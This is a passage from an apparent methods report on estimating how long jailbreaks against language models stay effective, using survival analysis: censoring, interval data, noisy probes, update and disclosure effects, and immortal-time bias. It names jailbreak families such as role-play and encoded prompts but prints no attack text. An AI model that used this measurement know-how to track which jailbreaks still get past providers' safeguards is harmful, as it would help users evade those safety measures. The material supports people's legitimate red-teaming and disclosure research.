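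Random assignment by request protects users less. With 90% of requests going to the patched version, the jailbreak works on 8% of tries for every user, so anyone can probably get through by repeating it. If the tester can tell from the responses that the unpatched version still answers some requests, they should keep recording a mixture. Otherwise, they can only compare the average with the threshold, and should note that the apparent death may be a partial rollout.

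## Estimating lifetimes from incomplete records

Suppose a tester follows 40 attacks. By the end of the study, 18 have stopped working, after 11 weeks on average, and the other 22 still work. In total, the tester observed 620 attack-weeks in which an attack was working. The 11-week average underestimates how long a jailbreak lasts because it leaves out the 22 surviving attacks, which had already lasted 19 weeks on average when the study ended.

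A better estimate divides the deaths by all the time in which a death could have occurred:

18 / 620 = 0.029 per week.

The half-life is then 0.693 / 0.029, or about 24 weeks. Because only 18 jailbreaks stopped working, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 15 to 38 weeks.

This calculation assumes a constant hazard, so that a week of observing a new attack counts the same as a week of observing an old one. The tester can check this by splitting the data by attack age. Suppose 12 of the deaths came in the attacks' first ten weeks, after six weeks on average, and every surviving attack was followed for at least ten weeks. That gives 12 deaths in the first 352 attack-weeks and six in the remaining 268, so the hazard seems to fall from 0.034 to 0.022 per week. But the ratio of the early hazard to the later one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 4. Forty attacks are too few to show whether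 the hazard is constant, which is a good reason to use a method that doesn't assume it is.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which earlier sections applied to tries. On the calendar clock, Ŝ(t) is the product of the factors 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ, one for each time up to t at which attacks die. Here dᵢ is the number of attacks that die at that time, and nᵢ is the number alive and under observation just before it. Each factor estimates the chance that an attack survives that time, given that it survived until then. An attack that leaves the study before dying counts toward nᵢ only until it leaves.

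*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) works through an example with eight items. Four die, at 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2 months. The other four are still alive when last observed, at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 months.

| Death at month | Under observation just before | Factor | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 3.1 | 5 | 4/5 | 70.0% |
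| 5.4 | 4 | 3/4 | 52.5% |
| 9.2 | 2 | 1/2 | 26.3% |

The median lifetime is 9.2 months, the first time at which the curve drops below one half. The four completed lives average only 4.6 months. The usual formula for the variance,

Var Ŝ(t) = Ŝ(t)² × sum of dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)],

gives a standard error of 0.20 at six months, so the true share surviving then could be anything from about 12% to 93%. After 12.1 months nothing is left to observe and the curve has to stop.

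Items with short records still help estimate longer lifetimes. In another of Kaplan and Meier's examples, 100 items start a two-year test, and 1,000 more join for the second year only. Of all 1,100 items, 280 survive their first year on test, or 25.5%. Of the 30 from the first group that begin a second year, 15 survive it. The estimate for two years is therefore 0.255 × 0.5 = 12.7%. Discarding the 250 newcomers that were still alive at the end would give 15 / 850, or 1.8%. A jailbreak study that keeps adding new attacks will also have many that nobody has yet followed for long.

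The opposite mistake is to assume that everything lost from view survived to the end of the study. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* points out that this makes the estimate too high.

### Deaths between probes

Kaplan–Meier needs an end date for each jailbreak that stopped working, but a tester who probes every two weeks can only narrow that date to a two-week window. The usual shortcut is to record the date of the probe that first finds the jailbreak no longer works. If the true end dates are spread evenly between probes, the recorded dates are late by half an interval on average. Jamoul, Collette and colleagues (2022), in *The case against censoring of progression-free survival in cancer clinical trials*, simulated patients whose disease progressed after a median of 12 months. With scans every two months, the estimated median was 13 months.

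Dating each death to the middle of its window, instead of to the probe that detected it, removes most of the error. *Estimating Typical Multiple Sclerosis Disability Progression Speed from Clinical Observations* describes this as a basic correction. The midpoint is a poor guess if deaths cluster, however. If a tester probes every Monday and the provider releases its updates on Tuesdays, most deaths will come one day after a probe. The midpoint will date those deaths two and a half days late, and the detection date will be six days late. Using detection dates also distorts comparisons between providers. If a tester probes one provider weekly and another every eight weeks, the second provider's deaths will appear to come about three and a half weeks later than the first's, even if both fix jailbreaks equally fast.

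Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, avoids choosing a date at all. If attack i last worked at time Lᵢ and had failed by time Rᵢ, its contribution to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data, is

S(Lᵢ) − S(Rᵢ).

For an attack that still works at its last probe, Rᵢ is infinite, so its contribution is S(Lᵢ). The estimate is the survival curve that maximizes the product of all the contributions.

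Turnbull's method estimates the survival curve by starting with a guess and refining it repeatedly. Suppose a tester probes ten attacks at weeks 2 and 4. Two stopped working by week 2, four stopped between weeks 2 and 4, and two still work. The other two missed the week 2 probe because of an outage, so the tester knows only that they had stopped working by week 4. The tester first assumes that a failure is equally likely in each period, and so counts each of these two attacks as half a failure in each period. The resulting totals give a new estimate of each period's share of failures, which the tester uses to divide the two attacks again, repeating the process until the estimates stop changing.

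| Round | Died in weeks 0–2 | Died in weeks 2–4 | Alive after week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 53.1% | 20.0% |
| Final | 26.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% |

So 73% of attacks survive past week 2 and 20% past week 4. The data don't show how the curve falls in between, so the median is between weeks 2 and 4, and a report should give it as a range. For the simulated patients, Jamoul and colleagues got a range of 11 to 13 months, which contained the true value. If all the attacks follow the same schedule and nobody misses a probe, Turnbull's estimate equals the Kaplan–Meier one on the probe dates, so the extra work is useful mainly when schedules are irregular. Free software can compute the estimate, including the R package that Belzile (2026) describes in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation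 for survival data*.

### Fitting a smooth curve

A third option is to assume a shape for the survival curve and estimate a few numbers that describe it. The Weibull curve is the usual first choice:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with age if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The half-life is λ × (ln 2)^(1/k). Fitting the curve to interval-censored data involves substituting the curve's formula for S into S(Lᵢ) − S(Rᵢ) and searching numerically for the λ and k that fit best.

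A Weibull curve gives a survival estimate for every date, including dates between probes, and usually a smaller margin of error than Turnbull's method. It also shows in a single number whether old attacks die more slowly than new ones, although a falling hazard may only reflect a mixture of weak and robust attacks. The cost is that the answer can depend on the assumed shape. These three curves all have 70% of attacks surviving at week 12:

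| k | Week 6 | Week 12 | Week 52 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 70% | 37% | 31 weeks |
| 1 | 84% | 70% | 21% | 23 weeks |
| 1.3 | 87% | 70% | 9% | 20 weeks |

A 12-week study of 40 attacks could not distinguish 80% from 87% at week 6, yet the predictions for a year ahead differ by a factor of four. Kaplan and Meier recommend using curves like theirs to suggest or confirm an assumed shape. For jailbreaks, a sensible routine is to draw the Turnbull curve first, overlay the Weibull curve, and treat anything beyond the last probe as speculation. Neither kind of smooth curve can show a sudden drop on the day of an update.

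### When probes give wrong results

We have assumed so far that every probe is correct. In practice, a probe can mark a live attack as failing, with probability a, or a dead one as working, with probability b. Suppose six weekly probes of one attack read works, works, fails, works, fails, fails. Turnbull's method could not use this record, because it would be impossible if probes were never wrong and attacks never revived.

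Balasubramanian and Lagakos (2003), in *Estimation of a failure time distribution based on imperfect diagnostic tests*, solved the same problem for infants who had repeated HIV tests. They consider every possible date of infection and calculate how probable the test results would be for each. For the jailbreak, let q₁ be the chance that it dies before the first probe, q₂ that it dies between the first and the second, and so on up to q₇, the chance that it outlives all six. The probability of the record is

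q₁ b³(1−b)³
+ q₂ (1−a) b²(1−b)³
+ q₃ (1−a)² b(1−b)³
+ q₄ (1−a)² a b(1−b)²
+ q₅ (1−a)³ a(1−b)²
+ q₆ (1−a)³ a²(1−b)
+ q₇ (1−a)³ a³.

In the third line, for example, the attack stops working in week 3, so the first two probes and the three failures are correct, and the fourth probe's "works" is false.

The next table uses a = 3% and b = 8%. These are roughly the error rates of the earlier rule, under which a probe counts as failed if fewer than three of its 20 tries are marked as successes. The last column also uses the invented hazard of 0.10 per week.

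| Death in week | Errors needed to produce the record | Probability of the record | Probability of this death date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three false "works" | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 2 | Two false "works" | 0.48% | 6% |
| 3 | One false "works" | 5.9% | 68% |
| 4 | One of each | 0.19% | 2% |
| 5 | One false "fails" | 2.3% | 22% |
| 6 | Two false "fails" | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Later | Three false "fails" | 0.002% | 0.2% |

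A rule that requires two failures in a row would put the death in week 5. The calculation gives week 3 a higher probability, because this probe produces a false "works" more often than a false "fails". If the error rates were swapped, week 5 would be more likely. The tester can include both dates by counting the attack as about two thirds of a death in week 3 and about a fifth of one in week 5.

To estimate the survival curve for a whole study, the tester writes such a sum for every attack, multiplies the sums together and finds the values of q that maximize the product. *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes* (Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian, 2015) shows that the product reduces to Turnbull's likelihood when the tests are perfect. The paper also extends the method to comparisons between groups and provides software.

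Ignoring the errors can badly distort lifetime estimates. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, simulated cancer patients with a true median of 34.2 months to progression or death. False reports of progression in a fifth of the patients who hadn't progressed cut the estimated median by 6.4 months. Late detection in half of those who had progressed raised it by 13 months. Irregular appointments alone changed it by less than a month. This suggests that, for a tester with a limited budget, probing jailbreaks accurately matters more than probing them on schedule.

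Errors can also hide a real difference between groups. Gu and colleagues simulated two groups with different disease rates and annual reports that were falsely positive a quarter of the time. When few people became ill, an analysis that treated the reports as correct underestimated the difference, measured as a log hazard ratio, by 90%. False positives could similarly make two providers that patch at quite different speeds look much the same. In the same simulation, missing a quarter of the true cases at each report had almost no effect.

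These methods need values for a and b, and whether the data can provide them depends on the probe schedule. Gu and colleagues explain that if testing stops at the first positive result, nobody can estimate both the error rates and the survival curve from the same data. Continuing to test on a fixed schedule makes this possible, because contradictory sequences like the one above show how often the test is wrong. Jailbreak testers should therefore keep probing attacks that seem to have stopped working. Assuming a Weibull curve also helps. In Balasubramanian and Lagakos's example, five test dates are enough to identify the two error rates and the curve's two parameters.

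The method assumes that, once the death date is fixed, errors at different probes are independent, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. If a tester's account always reaches a patched version while most users don't, every probe will wrongly read "fails", and six probes will count as six pieces of evidence even though they repeat one error. A judge that misreads a model's new style every week causes the opposite error, repeatedly recording a dead jailbreak as working. The basic version also assumes constant error rates, but an attack that fades gradually is harder to classify just after its success rate crosses the threshold. Balasubramanian and Lagakos faced a similar problem with HIV tests, which miss many infections for about the first two weeks, and they let the test be less sensitive during that period.

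An attack may also be ineffective already when it enters the study. If the judge mistakenly marks a useless prompt as a working jailbreak, its recorded lifetime will be very short. Gu and colleagues had the same problem, as about 4% of the women in their data who reported no diabetes at the start already had it. Their likelihood includes an added term for people who were misclassified on entry. A jailbreak tester can largely avoid the problem by requiring a second successful probe before admitting an attack, while still measuring its lifetime from the chosen starting date.

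### Why records stop early

All these methods require censoring to carry no information about an attack's prospects, and whether it does depends on why the record stopped.

Ending the study while some attacks still work usually doesn't bias the lifetime estimates, provided the tester fixed the end date in advance and didn't stop when the results looked good. It can bias them if a provider changes its practices during the study. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a new surgical technique introduced five years before the analysis, which affects only patients with less than five years of follow-up. Similarly, if a provider starts handling new reports much faster in June, the change affects only attacks reported since June, which have short records. The tester should then draw separate curves for attacks reported before and after the change.

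When a provider retires a model, every attack on it leaves the study on the same day. For that model alone, this has the same effect as the study ending. But if providers retire easily jailbroken models sooner, a survival curve that pools several models will lose those models' long-lived attacks early and make lifetimes look too short. *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses* (2026) handles the medical version of this problem, in which death ends the follow-up for a disease. It gives each person an unobserved risk factor that can affect both disease and death, and it allows for wrong test results. Using this method for jailbreaks would require data on many models, since one retirement reveals little about how retirement and attack lifetimes are related.

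A tester who runs out of money can drop attacks at random without biasing the lifetime estimates. The estimates are biased if the tester drops an attack after its first failed probe and records it as alive when last seen, because deaths are then recorded as censored. Davidov and colleagues let the number of tries depend on the prompt, provided the number is chosen before sampling. A tester could similarly decide at the start to follow severe attacks for a year and minor ones for three months, then analyse the two groups separately.

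Account bans are the most troublesome case. A provider is more likely to ban an account that sends flagrant attacks, and it may also patch those attacks sooner because they are easier to notice. Suppose half the attacks are flagrant, with a hazard of 0.20 per week, and half are subtle, with a hazard of 0.05. Bans end the records of flagrant attacks at a rate of 0.30 per week and never affect the subtle ones. After 12 weeks, 32% of all the attacks still work, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 44% because almost all the attacks still under observation by then are subtle. If flagrant attacks stayed effective longer than subtle ones, the estimate would be too low.

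The tester can't detect this problem from the times of deaths and bans alone because, as Kaplan and Meier point out, a model in which deaths and losses (here, bans) are independent can always reproduce such data. The tester also needs a variable that explains the losses. Here the tester would classify each attack as flagrant or subtle at the start, draw a curve for each group, and average the curves, weighting them by the groups' original sizes. This recovers the correct 32%, but it works only if bans are unrelated to lifetimes within each group, and it becomes imprecise when few flagrant attacks remain. A second authorised account is better still, since the tester can continue the same attack after the first account is banned.

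Suspending a service leaves a gap in the middle of a record, as when the suspension of Fable 5 interrupted Hall's tests. Jamoul and colleagues simulated a six-month hospital shutdown during which no patient had a scan. Recording each progression at the first scan after reopening raised the estimated median from 13 months to as much as 14.9. Treating patients who had progressed during the shutdown as lost from view at their last earlier scan raised it to as much as 18 months, because this method leaves out the progressions that happened during the gap but still counts the patients who went through it without progressing. If a jailbreak works before a suspension and fails after it, the tester should record a death somewhere in the gap and use Turnbull's method, which can handle the wide interval.

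### Attacks that died before the study

A list of the jailbreaks that work today is a biased sample of all jailbreaks ever found, because it overrepresents the long-lived ones. Suppose ten new attacks appear each week, of which five last two weeks and five last 50 weeks. At any moment, ten short-lived attacks and 250 long-lived ones are working. The average lifetime of newly found attacks is 26 weeks, but a tester who picks a working attack at random will almost always get one that lasts 50 weeks.

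The correction, called delayed entry, counts an attack as under observation only from the age at which it joined the study. Kaplan and Meier do this by treating late arrivals as negative losses, which add to n instead of reducing it. In an example with five attacks, A, B and E join on the day they are discovered, C joins when it is five weeks old and D when it is six weeks old. A stops working at three weeks, B at eight and C at ten, while D and E still work at 12.

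| Age at death | Counted from discovery | Actually under observation | Survival, uncorrected | Survival, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 5 | 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 weeks | 3 | 3 | 40% | 33% |

The uncorrected version counts C and D as surviving week 3, but they would never have joined the study if they had stopped working then. The corrected likelihood divides each attack's contribution by S(A), where A is the attack's age on entry. If the hazard is constant, leaving out the time before entry is enough. In the earlier example, attacks that were at least four weeks old when collected had a mean lifetime of 14 weeks, and subtracting those four weeks gives the correct mean of 10.

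Turnbull's method reaches the same result by adding back the missing cases, which Turnbull calls "ghosts". If the current estimate is that 60% of attacks still work at four weeks, each attack that entered the study at that age stands for 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 attacks. The extra 0.67 accounts for attacks that stopped working before they could be recorded.

The correction has limits. If every attack in the study joined at four weeks or older, the tester can estimate only how long attacks last once they have reached four weeks. The tester also needs to know each attack's age, so an undated prompt from an online forum is of little use. Whether and when an attack joins must not depend on how much longer it is likely to work. Turnbull warns of people who rejoin a health insurance programme because their health has deteriorated, and calls this "prognostic truncation". A researcher who rushes to submit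 an old jailbreak after hearing that a patch is coming would create the same bias.

A catalogue that keeps attacks after they stop working is much more useful than one that deletes them. 0DIN reruns its whole catalogue on every new model. If it also stores the dates of submission and of every later test, each attack could enter the analysis on the day 0DIN accepted it. Attacks that stopped working before anyone submitted them would still be missing.

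### How often to probe

Frequent probes add surprisingly little precision to a half-life estimate. If the hazard is constant and the probes are accurate, probing at intervals as long as the mean lifetime loses only 8% of the information that exact death dates would provide. With a mean lifetime of ten weeks, probing every four weeks loses about 1%. The number of observed deaths matters much more, and following more attacks increases it.

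Each of these 24-week designs uses 9,600 answers. The attacks succeed on 30% of tries while alive, the judge makes no mistakes, and a probe fails if none of its tries succeed. The last column shows the 95% interval for a true half-life of 24 weeks, ignoring false deaths.

| Probes | Attacks | Tries per probe | Live attack fails at least one probe | Half-life interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 40 | 10 | 50% | 15 to 37 weeks |
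| Every two weeks | 40 | 20 | 1% | 15 to 37 weeks |
| Every four weeks | 80 | 20 | 0.5% | 18 to 33 weeks |

The monthly design is best for estimating the half-life, but it would miss an attack that stopped working and then recovered within a month. It also could not show which of several updates in the same month stopped an attack. That requires probes at least once a week. Staggering the probes is a useful compromise. If a quarter of the attacks are tested in each week of the month, each attack needs no more probes than before, but some are always due for a test soon after an update. Turnbull's method can combine the overlapping windows.

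A study can also mix small, frequent probes with larger, rarer ones. *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* combines frequent, unreliable self-reports of disease with a rarer and more accurate test. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be five tries every week and 100 tries every two months. The large probes would help estimate the error rates of the small ones, and the small ones would narrow down the date when the jailbreak stopped working.

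### Attacks that may never die

On a frozen model with unchanging safeguards, some attacks may work for as long as the provider offers the model. Medical statisticians have a model for the mirror image of this, in which some patients are cured and never relapse:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t).

The cured fraction, c, is the share of cases that never have the event, and S₀ is the survival function of the rest. The name is misleading for jailbreaks, because the "cured" attacks are the ones the provider never fixes.

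Suppose 30% of attacks never stop working and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.10 per week. A tester who follows them all for 12 weeks and assumes a single constant hazard would estimate a hazard of 0.058 per week and a half-life of 12 weeks, which is close to the true 12.5. But the tester would also predict that 5% of the attacks will still work after a year, when the true figure is 30%.

No study can prove that an attack will never die, because a very low hazard would produce almost the same data. Kaplan and Meier consider a sample in which half the items die within one day and the rest are still alive after 1,000 days. They advise reporting 50% survival at 1,000 days and claiming nothing about survival beyond that. The tester can still bound the hazard. If 12 attacks go another 30 weeks without a death, that is 360 attack-weeks. By the same reasoning as for a run of failed tries, the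 hazard is below about 3 / 360, or 0.8% per week, with 95% confidence. If the hazard is constant, the attacks' half-life from that point is at least 83 weeks, which may well be longer than the provider keeps the model in service.

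## Measuring the effect of model updates and of disclosure

The methods in the previous section treat each death as separate evidence, but one update can stop many attacks on the same day. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) retested jailbreaks on two OpenAI models every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, an early version of the JailbreakRadar study. When OpenAI pointed the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version on 16 February 2024, all but one of the attacks became less effective. Human-written prompts largely stopped working, as did most prompts that disguise the request, for example by encoding it. Three automated methods that keep rewriting their prompts remained fairly effective. The name "gpt-4" pointed to the same version throughout, and attacks on it became only slightly less effective.

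### How much 18 deaths can show

In the earlier example, 18 of 40 attacks stopped working over 620 attack-weeks, which gave a half-life of 24 weeks and a 95% interval of 15 to 38 weeks. If 15 of those attacks had stopped working at a single update and the other three at different times, the estimated half-life would still be 24 weeks. But the tester would have seen only four separate events, one of which would largely determine the estimate.

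When deaths come in batches, the sum of the squared batch sizes gives a rough estimate of the variance of their total. For 18 separate deaths, the sum is 18. Here it is

15² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 228,

which is almost 13 times as large. The interval for the half-life widens to between 5 and 124 weeks. The data carry about as much information as 18² / 228 = 1.4 independent deaths, and with so few events even the wider interval is only a rough guide.

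With 400 attacks instead of 40, the tester could measure the effect of that one update precisely but would learn very little about the effect of the next one. To estimate that, the tester needs data on more updates, from a longer study or from more providers. Updates may be infrequent. In the token-probability tests by Chauvin and colleagues, each service changed an average of 2.2 times a year at the host Fireworks and 0.8 times at the host Chutes. At those rates, a half-year study of one service would include about one update or none. These counts exclude changes to separate classifiers, so safeguards may change more often.

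### A model of the weekly hazard

To estimate the effect of updates, the tester can use a discrete-time hazard model, which predicts whether each working attack will die in a given week. The data have one row per attack for each week it starts alive, with a 1 if the attack dies that week and a 0 if it doesn't. An attack that dies in its third week contributes 0, 0, 1, and one that leaves the study alive after three weeks contributes 0, 0, 0. The 40 attacks produce about 620 rows, of which 18 contain a 1. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) explains that any method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes can then estimate the hazard. Right-censoring needs no special treatment because a censored attack has no rows after it leaves the study.

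If h is the chance that a working attack dies in a given week, a suitable model is

log(−log(1 − h)) = a + b₁ × update + b₂ × reported + b₃ × public + u.

The term a depends on the attack's age. "Update" is 1 in weeks when the tester detected an update and 0 otherwise. "Reported" changes from 0 to 1 when someone reports the attack to the provider, and "public" changes from 0 to 1 when someone posts it publicly. The term u is specific to the attack's family.

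The double logarithm makes each factor multiply the underlying hazard, so exp(b₁) is the hazard in an update week divided by the hazard in an ordinary week. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* prefers this form to the more familiar logistic one when events can happen at any time within an interval. The next table is based on invented numbers. An unreported attack has a 1% chance of ceasing to work in an ordinary week. An update multiplies the hazard by 20, a report by 3 and publication by 2.

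| Chance of dying that week | No update | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported | 1% | 18% |
| Reported | 3% | 45% |
| Reported and public | 6% | 70% |

The model assumes that a report triples the hazard whether or not the provider ships an update that week. If the provider releases its fixes only in updates, a report will not change the hazard in the weeks between them. The tester can allow for this by adding a term for reported attacks in update weeks. If nobody tested an attack in week 5 and it had failed by week 6, the tester can use 1 − (1 − h₅)(1 − h₆) as the probability of that record.

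All the strings in a family share the same value of u. The model treats these values as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1, a family one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the hazard of an average family. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* uses this structure for patients in Queensland, with areas in place of families, to separate variation between areas from variation between patients. For jailbreaks, it would show how much lifetimes depend on the technique and how much on the wording. It also avoids counting ten strings from one family as ten unrelated attacks.

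The family term only partly solves the problem of batches, because it stays the same all year. One update may block role-play prompts and the next may block encoded ones, so the model also needs a random term for each update and another for each combination of update and family. Without them, the estimated effects of updates will seem far more precise than they are. If there are only two or three updates, that is too few to estimate how much these terms vary, and the tester should instead describe each update separately, for example by reporting that one blocked 15 of the 38 attacks that were working at the time.

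### Hazard per week and hazard per update

The hazard per update is the share of working attacks that an average update stops. It can rank providers differently from the hazard per week. Suppose provider A updates its model every four weeks and stops 20% of the working attacks each time, while provider B updates every week and stops 5%. After 12 weeks, 51% of the attacks still work against A and 54% against B. Users of the two services are exposed for about equally long, although each of A's updates stops four times as large a share.

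The hazard per week is therefore the right measure for questions about exposure. The hazard per update is better for judging how much an update accomplishes and for predicting the effect of changing the release schedule. If A stops updating for eight weeks, a forecast based on its usual weekly hazard is that 36% of the attacks will stop working in that time. A forecast based on the hazard per update is that none will, provided nothing else changes.

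To calculate a hazard per update, the tester needs a list of all the updates, including those that stopped no jailbreaks from working. A provider that constantly adjusts its classifiers may have no distinct updates to count, in which case the tester can estimate only a hazard per week.

Testers who have no list of updates argue in a circle if they infer an update from any week with several deaths. If 18 deaths fall at random over 24 weeks, there is about a 65% chance that at least one week will have three or more. A tester who treats that week as having had an update will find that updates raise the hazard more than fourfold, even if the provider changed nothing.

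The tester should determine the update dates from separate evidence, such as fingerprints or control prompts, before looking at when the attacks stopped working. If the attacks are the only evidence, the tester can use half of them to detect updates and the other half to measure their effect. This split keeps the tester from mistaking a random cluster of failures for the effect of an update. It still overestimates the average effect, because it misses any update that stops none of the attacks in the first half.

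### Why reported attacks differ from the rest

Providers may fix reported attacks sooner because of the reports, or because people tend to report the attacks that providers would have fixed quickly anyway. Severe or popular attacks are more likely to be both reported and fixed quickly, and a provider may notice the popular ones in its own traffic.

Suppose half of 100 attacks are severe, with a hazard of 0.20 per week, and half are minor, with a hazard of 0.05. Reporting has no effect on either hazard, but people report 40 of the severe attacks and only 10 of the minor ones. At the start, the average hazard is 0.17 among the reported attacks and 0.08 among the others, so reporting seems to double the speed of fixes. Comparing reported and unreported attacks within each severity level removes this false effect. A survival model can make the same adjustment if it includes severity and popularity,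 both scored before the report.

Another option is to report one flaw to many providers, which holds its severity roughly constant. *Whisper Leak* (2025) did this with a side channel, a flaw that leaks information through a system's outward behaviour, rather than with a jailbreak. Notifications to 28 providers began in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or never replied. Publication was delayed until November to give willing providers time to fix the flaw.

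This courtesy makes the effect of publication hard to measure. By November, the providers still exposed were mostly those that had refused, not replied or been slow. If few of them issued fixes after that date, that would not show that publicity is useless, because the most responsive providers had already acted. Jailbreak researchers who wait for a patch before publishing will create the same pattern, and those who publish because a provider has ignored them will make public attacks look long-lived. Adjusting for severity can't remove these biases, which is the main reason to assign reports or publication dates at random where that is safe.

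### The time an attack survives before its report

Comparing attacks that someone eventually reported with those that nobody reported adds another bias. An attack counts as reported only if it keeps working until someone reports it. Epidemiologists call such a waiting period immortal time, because by definition no one can die during it. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain this bias by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. If a study measures survival from when scientists publish their discoveries, the winners must live long enough to receive the prize, while the scientists they are compared with need not.

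An example with 100 attacks shows the size of the bias. Each attack has a hazard of 0.10 per week, and all are followed until they stop working. About 40 stop working in the first five weeks. In week 5, researchers report 30 of the 60 that still work, and the provider ignores the reports. The reported attacks last 15 weeks on average, and the other 70 last 7.9 weeks. Comparing these averages makes it look as if reporting an attack nearly doubles its lifetime.

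The remedy is to count each reported attack as unreported until the day of its report:

| | Attack-weeks | Deaths | Hazard per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: attacks ever reported | 450 | 30 | 0.067 |
| Wrong: attacks never reported | 550 | 70 | 0.127 |
| Right: time after a report | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Right: time without a report | 700 | 70 | 0.10 |

The correction moves 150 attack-weeks, five for each reported attack, from the reported group to the unreported group. The bias can also hide a real effect. If each report doubled the hazard to 0.20, the reported attacks would last 10 weeks on average, still longer than the 7.9 weeks for the rest. The weekly model avoids this bias as long as "reported" stays at 0 until the report.

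Medical researchers often make this mistake. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a study of 22,620 patients with chronic lung disease that counted people as users of an inhaled drug if they filled a prescription within 90 days of leaving hospital. The users' death rate appeared to be 29% lower, but patients who died early had less chance to fill a prescription and so be counted as users. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of national cancer database studies in which nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it.

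A simpler remedy is landmark analysis, in which the tester picks a date, drops the attacks that stopped working before it and compares the rest by whether they had been reported by then. In the example, a landmark at week 5 leaves 30 reported and 30 unreported attacks, and both groups last another 10 weeks on average. However, attacks reported after the landmark still count as unreported, so the method can understate a real effect. Yang and colleagues also warn that neither approach makes the groups comparable. Attacks that last long enough to be reported may be more robust than the average attack, so the tester should compare them with unreported attacks of the same age, severity and family.

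### Evidence from software security

Software researchers have studied disclosure this way for two decades. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports, to estimate how quickly vendors patched their products. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, a hazard about 2.4 times as high, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster and responded more slowly to those that CERT/CC had not handled. A later version of the study appeared as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

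A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), re-examines data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues shared. In a simple survival curve, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities took longer to patch than privately disclosed ones. The post suggests that people tended to disclose the most severe vulnerabilities privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and disclosure date in a Cox regression, it concludes that private disclosure delays patches by about 35% on average.

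That conclusion seems to be the reverse of what the regression shows. The model predicts the hazard of a patch, so a 35% increase means patches arrive sooner. If the post describes its variables correctly, its model agrees with the simple curve. The effect of disclosure also changes over time. For a vulnerability of average severity, the coefficients imply that the hazard of a patch under private disclosure was 2.8 times that under public disclosure in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. A study of jailbreaks should therefore check whether the effect of disclosure changes from year to year.

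More recent data suggest that the terms of disclosure matter. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to vendors, gives them 120 days to produce a fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found a median time to a fix of 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are just below the deadline, which suggests that vendors schedule their fixes to meet it. They cover only the vulnerabilities that vendors fixed, so they understate how long a typical vulnerability lasts. How programmes submit reports may matter too. Outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that programmes sent in bulk and 58% to 94% of those that programmes had selected carefully, though the two groups also differed in severity and quality.

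The comparison with jailbreaks fails in two ways. Vendors announce most software patches, so *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) could take its data from public databases and vendors' websites. For jailbreaks, the tester has to infer the date of a fix from answers that vary at random. A software patch also protects only the customers who install it. *SoK* cites a finding by Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025. The provider of a hosted model can protect every user at once, so exposure ends much sooner after a fix is released.

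The fixes also differ. A software patch usually corrects an identifiable fault in the code, whereas a provider may block one wording of a jailbreak and leave similar wordings working. Vendors often patch separate products on separate dates, while a single update to a model can stop all the attacks on it. Arora and colleagues' estimate is good evidence that disclosure can speed up fixes, but there is no reason to expect the same factor of 2.4 for jailbreaks.

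### Patched or retired

A jailbreak's record can end because the provider patched or retired the model. These are competing risks, since a retired model can't receive a patch. Suppose the weekly hazard is 0.03 for a patch and 0.02 for retirement. After a year, patches have ended 56% of the records, retirements have ended 37%, and 7% of the jailbreaks still work.

If the tester treats retirement as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of attacks that would be patched within the year if providers never retired models and kept patching at the same rate. That estimate is 79%. It is useful for comparing how fast providers patch, but they actually patched 56% of the attacks. Counting retirements as patches would wrongly raise the patched share to 93%. A report should give the hazards of patching and retirement separately.

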